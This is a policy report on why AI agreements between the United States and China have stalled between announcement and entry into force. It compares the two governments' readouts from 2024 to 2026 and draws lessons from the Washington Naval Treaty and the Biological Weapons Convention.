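# Why AI Agreements Between Rival Powers Stall Between Announcement and Entry into Force

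## The steps from announcement to entry into force

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments about how they will develop, use or oversee AI systems. It can take many forms, from a line in a press statement to a legally binding treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules, defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name. The United States has not ratified the convention, but *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) notes that US courts and the executive branch regard it as reflecting customary law on many matters.

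As far as public records show, no AI agreement between rival powers had reached a ratification vote by early December 2026. The United States and China had announced understandings on AI but had published no treaty text that a legislature could vote on. Evidence on the later steps therefore comes mostly from arms control and other bilateral deals.

A treaty usually goes through the steps below, and each step produces a document that outsiders can use to track its progress.

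| Step | What it produces | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' announcement | A public statement of shared aims | A joint statement, or each government's own summary |
| Negotiated text | Fixed wording that neither side can change alone | The initialled or signed text |
| Signature | An intention to join, or in some treaties full consent | The signature page |
| Domestic approval | Permission for the government to bind the state | The record of a vote or cabinet decision |
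| Exchange of instruments | Each state's consent to be bound | The instruments of ratification and a record of their exchange |
| Entry into force | Legal obligations | The treaty's entry-into-force clause, read with the date of the exchange |
| Implementation | Working procedures, changed laws, inspections | National laws and orders, inspection reports |

The order can vary. A legislature may give its permission before signature, and some treaties bind the parties as soon as they sign.

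### What happens at each step

After a summit, each government usually publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the statements that followed a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents. The one-page Chinese statement added that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so they had not yet signed it. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

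A government's readout of a meeting is better evidence of what that government wants to be seen agreeing to than of what the other side accepted. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both governments' accounts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's sentence does not mention military decisions, and it records a proposal by Xi rather than a joint conclusion.

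Negotiators remove that kind of gap by settling a single text. All the states drafting a treaty must consent to its wording, which their representatives then fix by initialling or signing it. If the treaty has two official languages, both versions carry equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise. If the versions conflict and ordinary interpretation cannot settle the matter, the Vienna Convention requires adopting the meaning that best reconciles them. Translation between English and Chinese is therefore part of the negotiation. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without further papers. Anyone else, including a treasury secretary, ordinarily needs "full powers", a document that authorises a named person to act for the state.

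A government that gives a simple signature, the usual kind in treaties among many states, signals that it intends to join later, while one that gives a definitive signature consents to be bound immediately. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states bring most bilateral treaties on routine and less politicised matters into force by definitive signature. An agreement on who answers a hotline could enter into force this way. Even after a simple signature, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A government that had signed a ban on AI control of nuclear launch would arguably breach this duty if it installed such a system while its legislature was still debating the treaty.

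A signed treaty can wait longest for domestic approval. States make signature subject to ratification to give themselves time to win approval and pass any laws they need, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) notes that there is generally no deadline for ratifying. In the United States, a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate acts on it or sends it back. GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's procedure manual, records that treaties returned in the 1930s, 1947 and 1952 included some from as early as 1910. Governments have good reason to settle their domestic law first, because once a treaty is in force, a party cannot use its own law to excuse breaking it.

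After approval, each government prepares an instrument of ratification. In the UN's practice, this is a short document that identifies the treaty, declares unambiguously that the state considers itself bound, and is signed by the head of state, head of government or foreign minister. Two parties normally exchange their instruments. In a treaty with many parties, each state deposits its own with a custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. Some bilateral treaties need only an exchange of notes in which each side confirms that it has completed its domestic procedures.

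Consent to be bound and entry into force are separate events, and the treaty's own clauses determine when it enters into force. A bilateral treaty may take effect on a set date, when the last party signs, or when the parties exchange instruments. If the text has no such clause, the treaty takes effect once every negotiating state has consented. Until then, the states can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally, though a state can normally end this by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

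The one prominent treaty on AI had still not entered into force by October 2026, more than two years after its first signatures. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), collected those signatures in September 2024. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China or Russia, and only one ratification, by the EU. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and then a waiting period of at least three months before it enters into force.

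Implementation begins when a treaty takes effect, or earlier if the parties apply it provisionally. The parties must perform the treaty in good faith. UN members must also register it with the UN Secretariat, which publishes it, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN organ.

### Two meanings of ratification

In the strict sense, ratification is one government formally telling another that it consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed. The word is also used loosely for almost any domestic approval, whether by a parliament, a cabinet or a ruling party. The United Nations handbook warns against confusing the two, since domestic approval does not by itself bind a state internationally. Here, "ratification" is used only in the strict sense, and approval within a country is called "domestic approval".

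American terms make it easy to confuse the Senate's consent with ratification. Senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", often without first considering the treaty itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, from the American Society of International Law, states that the Senate "does not ratify treaties". It consents to them, which requires a two-thirds vote, and the president then decides whether to ratify. If he does, according to an account published by the U.S. Senate, the secretary of state prepares the instrument of ratification, affixes the Great Seal and exchanges it with the other party. The United States therefore remains unbound after a successful Senate vote until the president acts.

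Congress can also approve some agreements by ordinary legislation, before or after signature. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes "report-and-wait" laws, which require the executive branch to submit a proposed instrument to Congress before it can take effect. All of these steps are forms of domestic approval, though news reports may call any of them ratification.

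European coverage of the AI convention, which is not a treaty between rivals, similarly confused signature with ratification. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, as consent to the EU's signature. The EU had already signed in September 2024, and the remaining step was ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026.

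### What a political commitment gives up

Governments can avoid this procedure by making a political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding. It needs no ratification and has no entry into force in the legal sense, so leaders can make one quickly. But it creates no legal duty to perform, does not bar governments from using domestic law as an excuse, and leaves existing domestic law unchanged. According to Mulligan, governments still face moral and political pressure to comply, which can be significant.

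Biden and Xi made a commitment of this type in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments had negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not adherence to it. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is a sensible model for AI, and it probably is for restraints that each government would choose anyway. It works less well for a restraint that a government would accept only if its rival did too, because that government needs some assurance that the rival will comply. In September 2026, 17 US senators called for a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push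 Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). Such an agreement would not have to go to the Senate as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote, because a president can also bind the country through an executive agreement.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding, which depends on what the parties intended. Many declarations are purely political, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A memorandum of understanding typically needs no ratification and often sets out the practical arrangements under a larger agreement.

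### Terms for the unfinished parts

A framework, as recent diplomacy uses the term, is an announced statement of shared aims that still lacks operating rules. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that in September 2026 Bessent said the two governments had "formalized" a series of AI dialogues, while shared protocols for critical threats remained a next step. A framework treaty, by contrast, binds its parties even when it sets few specific duties. States may add those duties later in a protocol, as they did for the ozone layer when they followed a 1985 convention with the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

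Operating rules are the definitions, thresholds, contact points, procedures and deadlines that the parties need to carry out a promise. For an incident channel, one rule would list the events that oblige a government to call. An interim agreement is a limited, temporary agreement that holds until the parties conclude a fuller one. The trade truce that Trump and Xi extended by two months in September 2026 is an example.

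Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping its promises. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors from each country visited the other's missile and bomber bases. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other tools for collecting information remotely, used to check compliance without entering the other's territory. The standard example is a satellite that photographs missile silos.

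### How the obstacles interact

Three difficulties cause much of the delay between announcement and entry into force. The parties need a way to check compliance (verification), each government needs consent at home (approval), and negotiators have to decide the order in which to settle terms (sequencing). Each difficulty also makes the others harder to resolve.

If Washington and Beijing tried to turn the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty, negotiators would have to define its terms before anyone could design inspections. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's version: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would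 work. "Major" might or might not include a cyberattack. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer switches the system on. Inspectors might need records from inside military command software to check the stricter version, while written orders might be enough for the looser one.

Senators would then have little to examine. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, explains that a treaty reaches the Senate with a protocol and annexes that set out details such as verification procedures. It cites reports that New START was about 20 pages long and its associated documents as much as 150. Nobody could yet write equivalent documents for the Shenzhen understanding. Senators do sometimes approve a treaty with no verification procedures of its own, as they did with the 2002 Treaty of Moscow on nuclear warheads. But inspections under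 an older treaty were still running at the time, and no older AI treaty exists to provide them.

Problems expected at later steps also hold up earlier ones. Military officials will hesitate to accept a definition before they know what access it would give foreign inspectors. Negotiators who expect their legislature to reject the agreement have little reason to make concessions on either definitions or inspections. Trump and Xi could announce their understanding without resolving any of this because it was a political commitment that needed no vote and included no inspections.

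## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

As far as public records show, the United States and China have never signed an agreement on AI. What they have agreed has to be pieced together from readouts, fact sheets and interviews. Without a signed text, the best method is to compare the two governments' accounts line by line, including the verbs and dates. If a phrase appears in both accounts in nearly the same words, officials probably negotiated it, since two press offices seldom write the same sentence by chance. Anything that only one government reports remains that government's claim until the other confirms it.

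### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit in California. The delegations signed nothing and issued no joint statement. In separate readouts, both governments called the discussion constructive, but the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

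Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported it. The White House also recorded a more general wish to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither government defined human control or explained how it would show it was keeping the promise.

The Lima understanding is still the best documented of the understandings on AI, because both governments included the same narrow promise in their published accounts. Read literally, the promise does not cover conventional weapons, cyberattacks or software that advises the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

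### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 produced clearer results on trade than on AI. The leaders chartered a Board of Investment, and a Board of Trade to manage trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the meeting helped the two countries approach AI issues more pragmatically.

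The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were using the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Small wording changes like this are often the only public evidence of bargaining. China probably requested the added word, since its commerce ministry puts mutual respect first when it lists its principles for trade talks.

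The most specific public statement on AI was Bessent's forecast in May that talks would start in four to eight weeks, or between 12 June and 10 July if counted from the end of the summit. 李 (2026) reported in *中美将举行人工智能对话* that on 7 September Beijing was still saying only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

The talks took place in the United States later that month, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. That weekend was 19 and 20 September, so the wait was about 18 weeks, ten weeks longer than Bessent's outer limit. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation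 mechanism. The two countries had held earlier AI talks in Geneva, but under a different US administration and outside the trade consultations.

### Washington, September 2026

The outcomes of the 23 to 25 September summit are the easiest to check because each government published a list of them within a day of the summit's end. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

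| Subject | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with nothing about a new term |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
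| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Military crisis memorandum | Absent | To be concluded "as soon as possible" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with Russia and China | Absent |

The two governments' lines on the purpose of the dialogue and on the incident channel match almost exactly, so officials very likely agreed on the wording. The dialogue and the channel are the summit's firmest AI outcomes. Both governments accept that the dialogue exists and that they should have a channel, but neither has said publicly which events would oblige it to use one.

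The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the "AI Dialogue" are the same thing. Trump has pushed for the new name because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House presented the change as agreed by both leaders, but China's foreign ministry kept writing "AI" in its English list, and Chinese state media still used it after the leaders met in November. There is no sign that Beijing has adopted the American term. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but it could in a binding text. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that an "SI incident" excludes an accident with a lesser model.

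The memorandum on military crisis communication appears only in the Chinese account, which describes a decision by both militaries and so needs confirmation from Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) provides some confirmation, since it attributes faster work on military crisis communications to both governments. Trump's call for three-way nuclear talks appears only in the American account, which describes his request without claiming that Xi agreed.

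Trump also set limits on the dialogue. Before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. In September he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

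Xi, by contrast, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, in remarks quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. The published outcome is closer to Trump's position. It provides for an exchange of views about risk and a way to report incidents, but promises no shared research or access to technology.

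### Military talks in November

The memorandum promised in the Chinese list covers military crises in general. It matters for AI because officers would probably use the same contacts if an autonomous drone caused a collision or a software error looked like an attack. A working group on crisis communication between the two militaries met on 2 and 3 November. No public report of that meeting or the next one shows that they have signed the memorandum.

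The next meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, under a separate, older arrangement for safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers reviewed how each side had carried out the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters and agreed on an agenda for their 2027 working group. China's defence ministry did not mention the crisis memorandum in its account. The maritime arrangement already has written rules and a yearly review of how both militaries apply them, while the AI channel still has no publicly known equivalent of either.

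### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nearly everything known about a military AI rule comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a routine supply order as well as an airstrike. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would leave smaller actions unrestricted. When the interviewer asked how the rule fitted with the AI race, he narrowed it again, to the launch of a major operation. It is unclear from the interview which version the leaders had accepted.

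Trump's remarks were vaguer. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither phrase refers to military use.

On AI, the Xinhua account, carried by Global Times (2026), contains only Xi's general call to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. He had said much the same at the White House on 24 September, before any military rule was in the news, so the account is weak evidence that he accepted something new in Shenzhen. But it does not contradict Bessent. Xi had already accepted the narrower nuclear promise in Lima, and he may well have agreed orally to a broader one that his officials chose not to publish.

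The US government does not appear to have published its own account of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen, although the White House issued a fact sheet within about two days of each of the two earlier summits of 2026. The closest thing to an account is a post on X by the White House's rapid-response account, which repeated Bessent's words. The White House had not answered a request for comment on the agreement when Frudd published his article.

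The lack of a text also makes it hard to tell whether the understanding has changed anything. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the military's use of AI and drones. A real limit on autonomy in major operations would have to appear in that command's orders. For now, the Shenzhen rule is best described as an American claim about a spoken understanding, since China has publicly endorsed only the general principle.

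### Promised dates and actual dates

The Board of Trade shows how long an announced body can take to start work. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in May, and in September the White House said that the leaders had "operationalized" it. But China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting, held by video, to 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That was 26 weeks after the Beijing summit and seven weeks after the White House's statement. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's agriculture working group first met on 23 and 24 November.

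Meetings did not bring immediate results either. The two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction but had not done so by 19 November (Reuters, *China says agriculture group under China-US Board of Trade to meet soon*). That day in Shenzhen, Trump credited the Board of Trade, which had met once, with bringing "greater balance" to trade.

By this measure, the AI dialogue started quickly. Its first round came about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, compared with 26 for the Board of Trade. One likely reason is that the two governments added it to trade talks they were already holding. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round.

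It is less clear whether the dialogue has continued. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported.

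UDN then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. UDN is the only source for that date, and it is unconfirmed whether the delegations met. The Korea Times had interpreted the November exchange promised in September as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments could say they had kept the promise. But a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The best proof of a second round would be a readout from China's commerce ministry, which announced the first, or from the US Treasury.

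The status of the incident channel is also uncertain. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Nine days later, The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious AI incidents. Neither account describes a channel that is already operating.

### Chip controls and the AI talks

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The United States already restricted direct sales of these chips to China, and the new rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and on 17 November Beijing warned that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

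The dispute did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Both governments publicly kept the dispute separate from AI safety. China left the chip rules out of its readout, and Bessent said human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times the omission did not surprise him, because Beijing was focusing on the general direction of the relationship.

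The officials who run the dialogue will find it harder to keep the subjects apart. They meet within the trade consultations, where China can be expected to object to chip controls, and China had already complained in Geneva about US technology restrictions. If Beijing wants to retaliate without reopening the tariff truce, it could postpone an AI meeting with little harm to itself, though no public evidence shows that it has done so.

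Bessent, who leads the American side, is another source of strain. In the CNBC interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for any AI-based attack. An incident channel depends on each government being willing to listen when the other says an event was an accident, and after those remarks Chinese officials may doubt that Bessent would.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's belief in a US lead in AI gives him more room to approve discussions with China. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both judgements fit the record so far, in which Washington has agreed to talk about risks while tightening the controls that protect its lead.

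### Miami and the record so far

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. In September both governments recorded the leaders' intention to attend each other's summits, but no AI agenda for Miami appears to be public. Trade will probably take up much of the time, since the truce runs out on 10 January 2027. A sentence on military use of AI that appears in both governments' accounts of the meeting would give the Shenzhen understanding the standing that the Lima statement already has.

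| Date and meeting | Announced outcome | Signed text | Operating rules | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | First formal AI talks | None | None | Constructive talks; concern about misuse, including by China | Constructive talks; objection to US restrictions |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None | Leaders affirmed the need for human control | Same promise |
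| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | Trade and investment boards; AI talks expected | No AI text published | None for AI | Bessent: AI talks in four to eight weeks | On 7 September, still only "in communication" on AI |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Dialogue and incident channel | None published | None published | "SI Dialogue"; next exchange "by November" | "AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in November" |
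| 2–3 November 2026, military working group | Talks on crisis communication | No signed memorandum reported | None published | Faster work on crisis communications, according to CBS News | Memorandum "as soon as possible", in the September list |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military AI decisions, according to Bessent | None published | None published | No autonomy for "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control |
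| 27 November 2026, date reported for the next AI dialogue | Unconfirmed | None reported | None reported | Bessent, beforehand: exchange methods for testing models | Caixin caption, beforehand: next dialogue set for November |

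## Choosing how much to promise

Negotiators have to settle scope first, because it determines whom they must persuade at home, what they must check abroad and how many terms they must define. Washington and Beijing have four main options: regular talks, an incident channel, a pledge about military use, or a binding limit on AI development.

| Option | Approval at home | Verification | Operating rules |
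|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Each leadership's consent, with no vote | None, since attendance is visible | Who attends, how often, which topics, what experts may share |
| Incident channel | Usually each leadership's consent; a binding version could be an executive agreement | Test calls, which show that the line works but not that a warning is true | Which events require a call, who answers, how fast, what information to give |
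| Pledge about military use | No vote for a political commitment; a two-thirds Senate vote if the United States makes it a treaty | Very hard, because the evidence lies in secret orders and command software | What counts as a "major" action and as human involvement, which systems the pledge covers |
| Binding limit on AI development | A treaty or legislation in the United States, and laws in both countries that bind private developers | Locating chips, monitoring their use, admitting inspectors | Thresholds, counting rules, banned research, penalties, terms for leaving |

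The difficulty rises unevenly down the table. A military pledge is almost as easy to approve as a round of talks, but it may be harder to verify than a limit on development, because a large data centre is easier to find than a setting in a weapon's software.

The two governments have announced the talks and the channel, and Bessent says their leaders have agreed on the pledge. Neither government has publicly offered the other a binding limit. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

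### Talking without signing

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute the week before the May 2026 Beijing summit, supports talks but opposes signing anything. Its main argument is that a binding limit holds back the country that honours it and rewards the one that cheats. R Street thinks this risk is especially high in AI, because outsiders cannot tell a research programme that complies with a treaty from one that breaks it. It sees no such risk in talks and crisis channels, because they do not slow American developers. R Street also worries that finance officials, who lead the American side, will accept technical limits because a signed text looks like a success at a summit.

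The advice to sign nothing goes further than this argument supports. R Street's model of useful contact is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments created by signing a memorandum in 1963. An agreement that names contact points and response times does not restrict anyone's research. R Street is really objecting to binding limits on development, and it bases that objection on two precedents, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

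### The naval treaty and open exit

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* page. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) gives the ceilings for the largest warships as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty appeared to work for about a decade, according to R Street. Japan then withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

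Japan did leave, but it did so openly, through a formal renunciation that EBSCO dates to 29 December 1934. Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended the agreement for all five powers two years later, so the tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States and Britain were then free to match Japan's total tonnage.

Britain and the United States were slow to rearm, partly because of habits formed under the naval treaty. Costlow, who draws mostly critical lessons from the treaty, reports that Congress hesitated to fund ships that might have to be scrapped under the next agreement, and that the United States sometimes built less than the treaty allowed. He quotes the naval historian John Maurer, who blames British and American leaders for trying to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of treating its collapse as a signal to rearm. This evidence suggests that expecting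 further limits did more harm than any legal restraint that bound only honest parties. An AI agreement could have a similar effect if, for example, Congress delayed funding defences against Chinese models because it expected a treaty to restrain them.

Historians also disagree about whether the Washington Naval Treaty failed. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) finds that John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington* makes a strong case that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well. On this view, its bad reputation comes from the world war that followed. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes a more ambitious aim, to leave each navy enough ships for defence while making victory too uncertain for anyone to risk war. Japan took that risk in 1941. The National Interest's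 *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that Japan had gained strategically from the limits, though its naval leaders did not think so.

The politics of 1922 were more favourable to limits than those of AI today. Costlow argues that arms control usually confirms cuts that governments already want, and all three leading naval powers were short of money. Japan's navy minister had already concluded that his country could not afford its planned fleet. Japan also accepted 60 per cent of American tonnage instead of the 70 it had demanded, because its naval leaders knew they could not outbuild the United States. The United States again believes it is ahead, but shows no wish to cut back. Trump put the American lead in AI at a year or more and gave it as a reason not to share technology with China.

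R Street is right that AI has no perfect equivalent of naval tonnage. It points out that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do. Supporters of a limit propose measuring the total number of calculations used in training instead. That number can be counted, but unlike tonnage, it changes in meaning as methods improve.

A limit could also redirect the competition. The naval treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and Japan went on to lead the world in designing heavy ones. A cap on training would give AI developers a similar reason to look for better algorithms. A country that left an AI agreement could also restart training on idle chips long before a navy could have finished a battleship.

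### The biological weapons ban and secret cheating

R Street's example of hidden cheating is the Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. R Street says that the Soviet Union began a huge secret programme immediately after signing and that the countries keeping the ban "never saw the defection coming", but both claims need correcting.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) gives a different order of events. The United States announced the end of its programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The convention therefore did not cause American restraint or Soviet cheating, though it gave the Soviet programme cover.

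It could do so because it contained no inspections. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. According to Cross (2021), US officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept on-site verification.

American analysts did suspect a violation. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people in 1979. *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, a 1980 report that the U.S. State Department later published, traced the outbreak to a military site that had "long been suspected" of weapons research. It also found a high probability that the site still had an active programme, although the State Department thought the evidence of current production inadequate.

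Washington lacked proof. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts how Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept investigators out. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992, almost 13 years after the outbreak.

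Over the same period, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* correctly accused Moscow of running a biological weapons programme, but also accused it of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Wampler and Blanton report that investigators never substantiated the toxin claims. Without a right to inspect, other governments had little way of telling a sound accusation from a mistaken one. R Street's account of the scale of the cheating, which American officials underestimated, is better supported. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities.

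The reasons Soviet leaders cheated are still disputed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors, including scientists' claims that the United States was doing similar work and a good chance of keeping the programme secret. Zilinskas infers some of this because the official records remain classified. In a history they wrote together, he and Leitenberg suggested that false stories planted by US intelligence about a continuing American programme may have led to the expansion of Soviet anthrax work (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews, the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the convention.

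What inspections could have achieved depends on why Soviet leaders cheated. If they cheated because they believed Americans were cheating, visits to American laboratories might have reassured them. If they wanted an advantage, inspections could only have deterred or exposed the cheating. Negotiators on AI would have to plan for both motives.

Of the four options, a military pledge looks most like the 1972 convention. It would forbid a practice without providing a way to inspect the secret facilities where violations would occur. A limit on training large models would be easier to check, because the work needs thousands of specialised chips. Research into better algorithms would be harder to check, like research in biology, because a small team can do it in ordinary offices.

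### Exchanging methods without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would avoid the problem of cheating by asking neither side for a concession. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. Their initial list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. Better tests are useful to a government whatever its rival does with them, so the exchange needs no verification and can begin before the two sides trust each other.

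They would exclude chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also want senior officials and technical experts in both delegations. In Geneva in 2024, Washington sent a technical team while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

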